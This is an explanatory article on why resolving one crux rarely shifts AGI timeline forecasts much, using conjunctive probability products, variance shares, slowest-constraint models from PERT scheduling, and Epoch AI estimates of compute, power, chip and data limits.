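# Why settling one question barely moves some AGI timeline forecasts: conjunctions and bottlenecks

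## Timeline forecasts, cruxes and constraints

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do the work people do. Forecasters differ over the date by a decade or more, and they tend to argue over single questions, such as whether training data will run out, whether companies can keep paying for more computing power, or whether AI will soon do most AI research. Answering one of these questions often leaves the disagreement about as wide as before.

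Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at 50% and 10%. They argue mostly about data. Ana is 90% sure that developers will find enough of it, Ben is 70% sure, and both believe that without it AGI will not come by 2032. If they learn for certain that data will not run out, Ana should go up to about 56% and Ben to about 14%, so the gap between them grows from 40 to about 41 percentage points. They did disagree about data, but Ben's pessimism rests mostly on other things, such as the cost of chips and the need for new ideas, and learning about data doesn't change his view of those.

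### Dates, probabilities and milestones

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over arrival dates. If T is the date the milestone arrives, the forecast gives, for every date t, the probability P(T ≤ t) that it has arrived by then. Forecasters often summarize this distribution with one number, such as the median (the date by which the probability reaches 50%) or the probability of arrival by a fixed year.

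The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has given forecasts both as median dates and as probabilities by a given date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cited an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo of a 50% chance of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" before 2029, which is the same as a median at the end of 2028. A probability other than 50% doesn't determine the median. For example, one person may give 10% by 2028 and another 30%, and both may have a median of 2035.

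How far a change in probability moves a forecast's median date depends on how steep the cumulative probability curve is. If a forecast places 4% of its probability on each year around the median, news that raises the curve there by 5 percentage points brings the median forward by about a year and a quarter. If it places only 2% on each year, the same 5-point rise brings the median forward by two and a half years. Very uncertain forecasters can therefore report large swings in their median after fairly modest news.

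Forecasts of "AGI" can refer to very different milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would give up its human engineers before giving up the AI. The Superhuman AI Researcher applies the same test to research staff. In *Notes*, informal updates from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa models when AI will automate 99% of AI research and development. The early 2025 essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* sets a much higher bar for AGI, defining it as AI that can cost-effectively replace people at more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet.

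AI could meet one of these definitions well before the other. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible 2030 in which AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks but still largely lags them at physical ones. That would satisfy someone forecasting "AI that does all cognitive work", but probably not someone using the 95% definition, which also requires physical work. Robotics is a serious constraint on the 95% definition and hardly one on an Automated Coder, so two people can argue about robots when only one of their forecasts depends on them.

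### Cruxes and conditional probability

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's forecast. The size of the change follows from conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another holds, which is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Here A is AGI by 2032 and B is sufficient data. Ana and Ben both think AGI cannot arrive by 2032 without sufficient data, so P(A and B) equals P(A), and good news about data divides each forecast by P(B). Ana's forecast rises from 0.50 to 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56, and Ben's rises from 0.10 to 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14. Bad news would have lowered both forecasts to zero, and they would have agreed.

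Most real cruxes are less decisive than that. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study that asked how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong forecasting record, gave a median of 8%. Their figure rose to 18% on the condition that AI systems outdo human researchers on month-long research projects. Specialists in AI forecasting had given 20% without that condition. So even after learning a favourable answer to a question that sounds close to decisive, the superforecasters would still have given a slightly lower probability than the specialists had given without it.

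To be consistent, today's forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts one would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose, for illustration, that the superforecasters thought the condition 30% likely. Then 0.08 = 0.3 × 0.18 + 0.7 × x, where x is their forecast if the condition turns out false, so x is a little under 4%. They should expect their forecast to rise ten points or fall about four, with an average move of six points in size. Medians of a group need not obey this rule exactly, but one person's forecasts should.

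*Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, a 2025 post, divides the timeline dispute into five cruxes. They are which trend to extrapolate, whether AI can improve itself through software faster than new hardware arrives, how sharply computing power turns into economic value, whether automating half of essential tasks is enough to set off runaway growth, and how much regulation, safety worries and supply problems slow progress. The post puts the median at 2026–2029 if three answers are favourable, and after 2040 if any two are unfavourable. This rule cannot be quite right as stated, since three favourable and two unfavourable answers would meet both conditions. Under either condition, though, a single answer is not enough to produce the forecast.

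### Compute, data and algorithms

Most proposed limits on AI progress concern three inputs. The first is compute, the hardware and processing power used to build and run models. More compute allows larger models and datasets, and lets a finished model work longer on a problem. Bengio and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. A shortage of electricity, chip factories or money could stop that growth. They judge that power and chips will probably suffice until 2030, even though the largest runs would by then draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, but they are less certain about money. A frontier training run already costs around $500 million in computing alone, the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and investors who see no return may stop paying.

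Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also treat it as unclear whether compute can keep growing at its current rate through 2030. In their model, spending on compute contributes to algorithmic progress, so if compute growth slowed, algorithmic progress would slow too.

Training data could limit AI progress. Datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of high-quality text. Bengio and colleagues note that models already train on datasets approaching that size. Video would add a hundred to a thousand times more tokens, though each carries less meaning than a token of text. Models can also generate their own training data, which works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

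The quality of data matters as well as the amount. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of published model recipes and public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12.0 times more compute-efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The experiments used at most 10^19 arithmetic operations, about ten million times fewer than the largest training runs, so the ratio may not hold at the frontier. The results still suggest that developers who run out of new data could keep making progress by improving the data they have.

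Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute and data. Bengio and colleagues report efficiency gains of two to six times a year, with wide uncertainty. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is at the top of that range, estimating that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The worry is that these gains depend on ideas, which nobody can schedule. The *What Indicators* essay estimated that transformative AGI within three or four years would take at least one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers also have to test their ideas. The *Five Hinge‑Questions* post relays an argument from Ege Erdil, who expects long timelines, that every major algorithmic advance so far took between a thousand and a hundred thousand days of processor time in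 experiments. If that is right, a shortage of compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

The binding constraint, or bottleneck, is whichever of these currently limits the pace of progress. Adding more of the other inputs does little until the bottleneck eases, and then another constraint may take over. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes the strong form of this view, in which speeding up only one of two research inputs hardly helps because the slower one holds progress back.

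Which constraint binds, if any, is an open question. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found little expert consensus on whether AI progress would plateau, continue or accelerate. Evidence from later that year leans towards acceleration but doesn't settle what might stop it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. This suggests that a data shortage is not yet limiting progress at OpenAI. But the figures come from predicting one company's own code, and they don't separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms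 or more compute. They also leave out reinforcement learning, a later training stage that does not affect pretraining loss, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out.

Assessments of AI progress in 2026 conflict. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Stanford study that describes scaling as hitting limits. Five days before that article, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Much of the evidence allowed several interpretations, and outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion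 because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

Davidson thinks the METR result counts only against the strong version of the bottleneck view. Research labour had grown quickly while compute growth had not sped up, and the pace of progress still doubled, contrary to what the strong version predicts. Compute could still become the binding constraint somewhat later, which Davidson thinks was always the more plausible version. Someone who held that version before November 2026 can still hold it, but with a later date for when compute becomes the constraint.

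### All the conditions, or the slowest one

A forecast can combine constraints by multiplying or by taking a maximum. A conjunctive forecast fixes a year, lists the conditions that must all hold for the milestone to arrive by then, and multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones. The *What Indicators* essay uses this structure but assigns no probabilities. It describes AGI before the end of 2028 as hard to imagine unless "more or less all" of the following occur: several major breakthroughs in quick succession, small advances in training that trigger large ones in planning and robustness, and very fast gains in algorithmic efficiency that offset the slow growth of chip production.

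The alternative is to estimate when each constraint will clear and take the latest date. If developers solve the data constraint in 2028, electricity in 2030 and the missing ideas in 2034, the milestone arrives in 2034. If new evidence shows that the data constraint will clear in 2027 instead, the forecast stays at 2034, but the same news about the missing ideas moves it four years earlier, to 2030, when the electricity constraint clears.

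The product and the maximum describe the same situation, because the milestone arrives by year t only if every constraint has cleared by t. The probability that the last constraint clears by year t is therefore the probability that all of them clear by then, which the conjunctive forecast for that year calculates by multiplication.

### Percentage points and ratios

Whether a forecast has "barely moved" depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The superforecasters' rise from 8% to 18% is ten points and more than doubles the probability, while a rise from 45% to 55% is also ten points but multiplies the probability by only 1.2. In the invented example, the news about data raised Ana's forecast by almost six points and Ben's by about four, but as a ratio it raised Ana's by a ninth and Ben's by three sevenths. The two measures disagree most at low probabilities,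 which forecasts that multiply many conditions tend to produce.

Whether to measure a shift in percentage points or as a ratio depends on the purpose. Someone weighing an expected loss should count points, since two extra points of probability add the same expected loss at 1% as at 50%. A move from 1% to 3% matters to someone who would act once the chance of AGI by 2032 passes 2%, but someone whose threshold is 20% can ignore it. Near certainty, the ratio depends on which outcome it describes, because going from 98% to 99% hardly changes the chance of arrival but halves the chance of non-arrival. A three-point shift is hard to interpret without the starting figure, because it quadruples a forecast of 1% but is a small change to a forecast of 50%.

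## Forecasts that multiply several conditions

To write a conjunctive forecast as a formula, let q1 be the probability of the first condition, q2 the probability of the second given that the first holds, q3 the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. The probability of the milestone is then

P = q1 × q2 × … × qn

By the chain rule of probability, the product is exactly the probability of the forecast outcome if every condition on the list is necessary and all of them together are enough. Each probability must assume that the earlier conditions have been met. For example, companies may be unlikely to build the chip factories AGI would need, but much more likely to build them once someone has invented AGI and wants to run it everywhere. The second probability belongs in the product.

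Learning that condition i holds changes its factor from qi to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so the forecast rises from P to P/qi. Ana and Ben followed this rule when they learned that data would not run out. Learning that the condition fails makes both the factor and the forecast 0. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average to P, as consistency requires: qi × P/qi + (1 − qi) × 0 = P.

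Confirming a condition that had an 80% chance multiplies the forecast by 1.25, regardless of the other conditions' probabilities. That raises a 60% forecast by 15 percentage points and a 0.6% forecast by 0.15 points.

### Ten conditions for 2043

A 2023 forecast illustrates the rule with real estimates. In March 2023, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, invited essays on the probability that developers would build AGI by January 1, 2043. They defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less. The contest panelists' own probabilities ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated the probability at 0.4%.

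They called the milestone "transformative AGI" and defined it strictly. The AI must be in large-scale use by 2043 and cost no more than $25 an hour, including computing, any robot body the job needs and a share of the training cost. Automating every driving job with self-driving vehicles would not be enough, nor would an AI as intelligent as a person that cost too much to run widely. Such a strict definition makes a large difference to any forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite an expert survey with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also report that forecasts have moved earlier across methods, with central estimates from prediction markets and compute-based models now in the 2030s.

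Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split the milestone into ten conditions. The table gives their estimate for each, conditional on the earlier ones, and what the 0.4% becomes if a forecaster learns that this one condition holds.

| Condition, by 2043 | Estimate | Forecast if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 0.67% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 1.0% |
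| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 0.67% |
| Industry massively expands chip and power production | 46% | 0.87% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.57% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.44% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.57% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.44% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.42% |

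The running-cost step has the lowest estimate, so learning that it would succeed would raise the forecast most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of that. They put the hardware of 2023 about five orders of magnitude behind the brain in cost efficiency and expected it to improve by at most two within 15 years. On those estimates, the step succeeds mainly if AGI needs far less computation than a brain does. Yet that knowledge would raise the forecast only from 0.4% to 2.5%, well below the forecast of the panel's most sceptical member. Learning that the first three steps would all succeed would raise it to about 10%, the bottom of the panel's range.

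Setting the first two steps and all five derailment steps to 100% gives only 4.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that passing 10% takes something as extreme as doubling every software and hardware estimate, capped at 100%, and also ruling out any delay from regulation or AI itself. Those changes give about 14%.

A milder change to all ten conditions has a much larger effect. Someone who thinks each failure is only half as likely as the paper's estimates imply would put running costs at 58% instead of 16%, war at 85% instead of 70%, and so on. The product is then about 12%, thirty times the paper's figure. Settling any one row of the table in that person's favor would still leave most of the disagreement, because it is spread over the other nine.

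"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" acknowledges that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten equal conditions multiply to 50% only if each has a 93% chance, and to 10% only if each has a 79% chance. The paper's ten estimates are equivalent to ten conditions at 58%. To check that the list could produce a high answer, the paper also applies it to the year 2100. The estimate for running costs rises from 16% to 75%, the estimate for chips and power rises from 46% to 99%, and the fast-learning condition is dropped because slow training would have time to finish. The product is 41%, so the framework can give a high number, and the low one for 2043 comes from the estimates and the short deadline. But multiplication also compounds any pessimism that the estimates share, so a forecaster who is slightly too pessimistic about each of ten conditions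 ends up far too pessimistic overall. Both the estimates, which date from June 2023, and the choice of conditions are open to dispute.

The last column of the table assumes that learning whether one condition holds doesn't change the probabilities of the others. If it does change them, the forecast should be divided by the condition's overall probability instead of the conditional probability on the list. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that their unconditional probability for the expansion of chips and power was substantially lower than 46%. If that probability were 20%, for example, news of factory-building on that scale would multiply the forecast by 5 instead of 2.2, because it would also be evidence that the earlier steps had gone well.

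Many of the questions people argue about concern only part of a condition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would push transformative AGI past the deadline at about 75%, for a 30% risk of derailment by war. If a severe war broke out, the chance of avoiding derailment by war would fall from 70% to 25%, and the forecast would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point, from 0.40% to 0.14%. Certainty that no severe war was coming would raise the forecast to 0.57%.

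### How much uncertainty one answer removes

The effect of an answer depends on how far it would move the forecast and on how likely it is. The variance share combines the two. Let Y be 1 if the milestone arrives by the chosen year and 0 if it does not. The variance of Y is P(1 − P), which is zero when the forecaster is certain either way and largest at 50%. After the answer to a question with probability q of going well, the forecast is P/q with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. The variance of this new forecast around its average, P, is

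q × (P/q)² − P² = P² × (1 − q)/q

Dividing by P(1 − P) gives the fraction of the original uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove:

variance share = [P/(1 − P)] × [(1 − q)/q]

This is the first-order Sobol index from sensitivity analysis. *Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation* (2011) gives the general formula Var(E(Y|Xi))/Var(Y), where Xi is the uncertain input and Y is the output.

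Augenblick and Rabin (2019) proved in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that, for anyone who updates rationally, the variance of a future forecast equals the uncertainty expected to be removed by then. More precisely, the expected squared change in a probability p equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). In one of their examples, an observer forecasts whether two fair coins will both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. The first toss moves the forecast by 25 points, to either 50% or 0%, and so removes 0.25² = 1/16, a third of the uncertainty. The second toss removes the other two thirds on average, although the coins are identical, because the forecast is by then either already 0% or at 50%, from which it must move to 0% or 100%.

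In the forecast for 2043, P/(1 − P) is about 0.004. For the running-cost step, (1 − q)/q is 5.25, and multiplying the two gives a variance share of about 2%, the largest of the ten. The share is 0.6% for the fast-learning step and 0.3% for the algorithms step, and all ten shares add up to only about 4%.

The other 96% comes from combinations of answers. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) describes the standard method, in which higher-order indices measure the effects of inputs acting together and a "total" index adds all of an input's interactions to its own effect. The method requires independent inputs, so it is an approximation for the ten conditions. Under that assumption, a condition's total index is (1 − q)/(1 − P). For running costs this is 84%, compared with a first-order share of 2%.

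The gap between 2% and 84% is easier to understand if we imagine that the forecaster learns the other nine answers first. About 97.5% of the time, at least one is bad and the forecast drops from 0.4% to zero, which removes little uncertainty because there was little to begin with. The other 2.5% of the time, all nine are good. The forecast rises to 16%, and the answer on running costs, which would barely move the forecast today, decides the outcome.

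The shares are larger for a forecast that starts at 50%, but they still shrink as the number of conditions grows. With n equally likely conditions, each has probability 0.5^(1/n), and the formula reduces to 2^(1/n) − 1.

| Number of equal conditions | Probability of each | Forecast after one good answer | Variance share of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 71% | 41% |
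| 5 | 87% | 57% | 15% |
| 10 | 93% | 54% | 7% |

Settling the only condition in a forecast settles the forecast, but with ten equally likely conditions, complete certainty about one would be expected to remove a fourteenth of the uncertainty. Real conditions are rarely equal, though, and a single unlikely one can account for a large share. In the forecast for 2100 by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, running costs have a variance share of 23% even though there are nine conditions, because that condition has by far the lowest estimate and the overall probability is no longer close to zero.

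### Small moves and rare collapses

Two quite different forecasters can both have a low variance share. One is the sceptic, whose forecast is 0.4%. It falls by 0.4 points if running costs turn out badly and rises by 2.1 points if they turn out well. No single answer in the table can move it further, so the sceptic seems immovable when changes are measured in points. But a favourable answer on running costs multiplies the forecast by more than six.

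A confident forecaster at 90% who relies on ten equally likely conditions must give each a probability of about 99%. About 99 times in 100, settling one of them brings a good answer, which raises the forecast only to 91% and will seem to have made no difference. A bad answer lowers the forecast to zero. Each answer accounts for about 10% of the variance, several times the share of running costs in the sceptic's forecast, but nearly all of that 10% comes from the unlikely bad answer.

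A rational forecast can therefore move in the same direction repeatedly. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that the rule about averages does not require rises and falls to be equally frequent. A forecaster may expect many small rises, provided that a small chance of a large fall balances them. Lewis's main example is an event that could happen at any time before a deadline. Each day without the event lowers its probability a little, and the event itself would raise it to 100%.

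Some of the ten conditions for 2043 require an event to happen, and others require one not to happen. If each year had the same chance of producing the discovery that the algorithms step requires, a year without it would lower that step's probability from 60% to about 58%. By the same reasoning, a year without a derailing war would raise the probability of the war step from 70% to about 71%. A year with no news therefore lowers some factors and raises others. A breakthrough would suddenly raise the forecast, and a derailing war would lower it.

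This makes it hard to tell from outside whether a stable forecast is reasonable or stubborn. Augenblick and Rabin found that a single record of beliefs can statistically rule out rational updating if it swings widely enough, but never because it moves too little. When they tested the beliefs of more than three thousand forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found that the forecasters moved on average about 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Those were mostly ordinary questions that resolved within a few years, so the result may not carry over to AGI timelines, where people have staked out public positions.

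Good news is also weak evidence about who was right to be confident. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90% and one person says 99% on each. Nine of the ten events happen. That person scores better than the crowd on nine questions but worse overall, because the penalty for the one miss outweighs the nine small gains.

A small difference in confidence about each condition becomes a large difference in the forecast when the conditions are multiplied. Ten conditions at 90% each give a forecast of 35%, while ten at 99% give 90%. If the first three conditions are met, the forecasts rise to 48% and 93%. That result favours the more confident forecaster by a factor of only 1.3, because that forecaster thought it 97% likely and the other thought it 73% likely. A single failure among the remaining seven would reduce both forecasts to zero and count against the more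 confident forecaster by a factor of ten.

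## Forecasts that wait for the slowest constraint

To forecast a date from the slowest constraint, let T1, T2, …, Tn be the dates on which n constraints clear. The milestone arrives when the last of them does:

T = max(T1, T2, …, Tn)

If the constraints are independent, meaning that the date of one gives no information about the dates of the others, the conjunctive forecast for date t is a plain product:

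P(T ≤ t) = P(T1 ≤ t) × P(T2 ≤ t) × … × P(Tn ≤ t)

Real constraints are often linked, but the independent case is enough to explain why good news about one of them often does little.

### Three equal constraints

Suppose that a milestone can't be reached until constraints on compute, data and algorithms have all cleared. Each remaining constraint has the same chance of clearing every year, and the average wait for each is 5 years. The waits follow an exponential distribution, which is memoryless, so a constraint that has already lasted four years will still last another 5 years on average.

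The expected wait for all three constraints to clear is 9.2 years. The first to clear takes an average of 5/3 years, or about 1.7, the next takes another 5/2, and the last takes another 5. Learning that one constraint has already cleared shortens the expected wait by 1.7 years, to 7.5. Learning that a second has cleared shortens it by another 2.5 years, to 5.

If forecasters instead learn that one constraint will take exactly 15 years, the expected wait rises to about 15.5 years. The milestone cannot arrive before year 15, and there is a 10% chance that at least one of the other two constraints takes even longer. The increase is 6.3 years, almost four times the reduction from the best possible news about the same constraint. The reduction is smaller because the milestone would still have to wait for the other two constraints, whereas one late constraint delays it however early the others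 clear.

Learning exactly how long one constraint will take would make the expected date earlier if the answer were under about 6.7 years, and later otherwise. The shorter answer has a 74% chance, so someone with this model should expect the answer to usually move the date slightly earlier, and occasionally much later.

Similarly, the median wait is 7.9 years with three constraints and 6.1 with two. Each constraint alone has a median of only 3.5 years, but the chance that all three have cleared by then is one in eight. A forecaster who considers the constraints one at a time may therefore wrongly give 3.5 years as the median for the milestone.

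### Which constraint is likely to be last

If the average waits are 2 years for compute, 4 for data and 12 for algorithms, the expected wait for the milestone is 13.2 years.

| Constraint | Average wait | Chance of clearing last | Years saved if it clears today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2 years | 7.6% | 0.15 |
| Data | 4 years | 21.7% | 0.9 |
| Algorithms | 12 years | 70.7% | 8.5 |

Someone with this forecast could learn that developers had completely solved the compute problem and move the date only eight weeks earlier. Compute is the last constraint to be solved about one time in thirteen. Otherwise, another constraint sets the date, so solving compute sooner saves no time.

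Clearing a constraint shortens the expected wait by the chance that it would have been last, multiplied by the average gap between it and the second-to-last constraint when it is last. With exponential waits, that gap equals the constraint's own average wait. Data has a 21.7% chance of being last and an average wait of 4 years, so clearing it saves 0.9 years. In the earlier example, each constraint had a one-third chance of being last and an average wait of 5 years, so clearing one saved 1.7 years.

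If a constraint slips by one day, the milestone also slips by a day if that constraint is the last to be met, and otherwise does not move. For small delays, the expected slip in the milestone is therefore the delay multiplied by the probability that the constraint is last. This holds for any distribution of waits, and for linked constraints if the delay doesn't change when the others are met. In the table's example, a month's delay to compute moves the expected date by about two days, and a month's delay to algorithms moves it by three weeks.

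Large delays do more than this rule predicts, because they make the delayed constraint more likely to be last. A ten-year delay to compute would push the expected date back by about 3.5 years, while the rule predicts nine months (7.6% of ten years). For a median date, the rule uses the chance that the constraint is last given that the milestone arrives exactly at the median. The median wait here is 9.7 years, and the chances at that point are 4% for compute, 26% for data and 70% for algorithms.

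### The same rule in project planning

Project planners worked on this problem long before AI forecasters did. In the late 1950s the US Navy developed a scheduling method called PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique) for its Polaris missile programme. Planners replaced each activity's uncertain duration with its average, then looked for the longest chain of activities, the "critical path". Möhring (2012) credits the mathematician Ray Fulkerson, in his work on projects with random job times, as one of the first to recognise the deficiency of the planning methods of the time.

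Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave formulas for the average of the latest of several dates when the dates follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. For two independent dates with averages m1 and m2, the expected later date is

E[T] = p × m1 + (1 − p) × m2 + s × φ((m1 − m2)/s)

Here p is the probability that the first date falls after the second, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two dates, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Suppose one constraint clears on average at the start of 2031 and another at the start of 2033, each with a standard deviation of two years. The second has a 76% chance of clearing last, and the expected date for both to have cleared is about five months into 2033. Learning that the first had already cleared would move that date only those five months earlier.

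Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, restated Clark's formula and named an activity's probability of lying on the longest path its criticality index. Van Slyke estimated the index by simulating each project 10,000 times with random durations and counting how often each activity lay on the longest path. In one network, an activity outside PERT's critical path was on the longest path in 72% of runs, more often than any other activity, because several rival chains passed through it.

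Van Slyke also pointed out that planning with averages always gives too early a date. The size of the error depends on how close the parallel activities are in average length. When an activity averaging 10 time units ran alongside one averaging 5, the project took 10.00 on average. When the second activity averaged 9.5, the project took 10.35, and with ten parallel activities that all averaged 10, it took 11.65. *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* lists optimistic completion times and misidentified critical paths as known faults of the method.

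An AI forecaster can make the same mistake by estimating an average date for each constraint and taking the latest. For the three unequal constraints above, this gives 12 years, but the true expectation is 13.2. For the three equal ones, it gives 5 years, but the true expectation is 9.2. The error is tolerable when one constraint is far behind the others and large when several are close.

### Four limits on a training run

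Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, applied a similar structure to real constraints. Compute for the largest training runs was then growing about fourfold a year, which would lead to runs of about 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations by 2030, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The study estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow by then, and the smallest of the four caps sets the limit. This is the maximum rule in another form, because a run of a given size becomes possible when the last of the four supplies is large enough.

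For power, Epoch AI projected that American data centres would grow from about 40 gigawatts of capacity to 90 by 2030, leaving about 30 for AI after other uses. If the best-supplied company could put a quarter of that into one training run, it would have about 8 gigawatts, more than the 6 needed for a run on trend. For chips, Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited mainly by advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and by the supply of fast memory. For data, it counted about 500 trillion words of unique text on the indexed web and estimated that images, video and audio might triple the usable amount.

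The last constraint is latency. Each batch of training data has to pass through the model's layers in sequence, and the next batch has to wait for the result, so beyond some point adding chips doesn't shorten the wait.

The last column of this table gives a rough estimate of each constraint's criticality index, based on the study's ranges. The estimates are illustrative and are not Epoch AI's own results. They treat the ranges as independent 80% intervals from distributions that are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale.

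| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (operations) | Rough chance of being the lowest cap |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 59% |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 23% |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 17% |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | under 1% |

On these assumptions, removing the data limit would raise the median size of the largest possible run by a factor of only 1.3, or a little over two months of progress if compute grows fourfold a year. Removing the power limit would raise it by a factor of 3.6, or about eleven months. Epoch AI called data the most uncertain of the four constraints, but learning that the data limit was high would have changed little, because most of its estimated range is above the limits set by power and chips.

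The calculation is crude. It leaves out links in Epoch AI's model, such as the fact that heavy investment in chips tends to come with heavy investment in power. It also puts the median run at about 10^29 operations, half the size that Epoch AI judged likely to be feasible. Its ranking of the constraints is more trustworthy than its estimates of run size, and matches Epoch AI's view that power would probably be the first constraint to limit training runs and chips the second.

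The study left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that such a run would cost. Because the slowest constraint sets the date, adding a constraint can only leave the date unchanged or make it later, so leaving out money gives a date that is too early if money turns out to be the slowest constraint. Epoch AI also left data generated by AI models out of its estimate, which could have the opposite effect because it thought such data would probably help. But it estimated that generating the data would take about as much compute as training on it, so solving the data problem this way would increase the demand for chips and power.

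### Where those limits stand in late 2026

Epoch AI's later study, *AI in 2030*, also concluded that scaling can continue, judging it feasible for compute, data, hardware and energy all to keep growing exponentially until 2030. It named changes in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most credible reasons growth might depart from this trend.

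Supply has grown quickly since 2024, though by less than fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running collection of findings, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since then. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a little over threefold a year.

One company's compute can grow faster than the world's total supply if the company takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. But this source of growth is temporary. If a company quadruples its compute each year while supply grows 2.5-fold, its share grows 1.6-fold a year, so a company starting at 10% would need the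 entire supply within about five years.

Construction time is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that xAI built its 300-megawatt Colossus cluster in 122 days, but that data centres above a gigawatt usually take one to three years. Meta's planned Hyperion cluster, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. The date when the largest runs will have enough power and buildings therefore depends partly on when companies decide to start building.

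Companies also divide their compute differently from what the 2024 study assumed. The study supposed that a developer could put as much as 80% of its capacity into training at the start of a large run, but Epoch AI has since described AI's power demand as split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If a company could spare only a third of its capacity for the largest run, the power cap would fall by more than half. In May 2026 Epoch AI also found that demand for model output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which makes it more expensive to reserve chips for training.

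A current shortage may not be the last constraint to be resolved. Limits on the largest training run also don't necessarily limit AI capabilities, and newer evidence suggests the connection is weaker than the 2024 study assumed.

### How much recent progress came from compute

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of the company's capability gains over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The 2024 trend, which started from runs of about 5 × 10^25 operations and quadrupled each year, would have put the largest runs at about 10^27 by the end of 2026.

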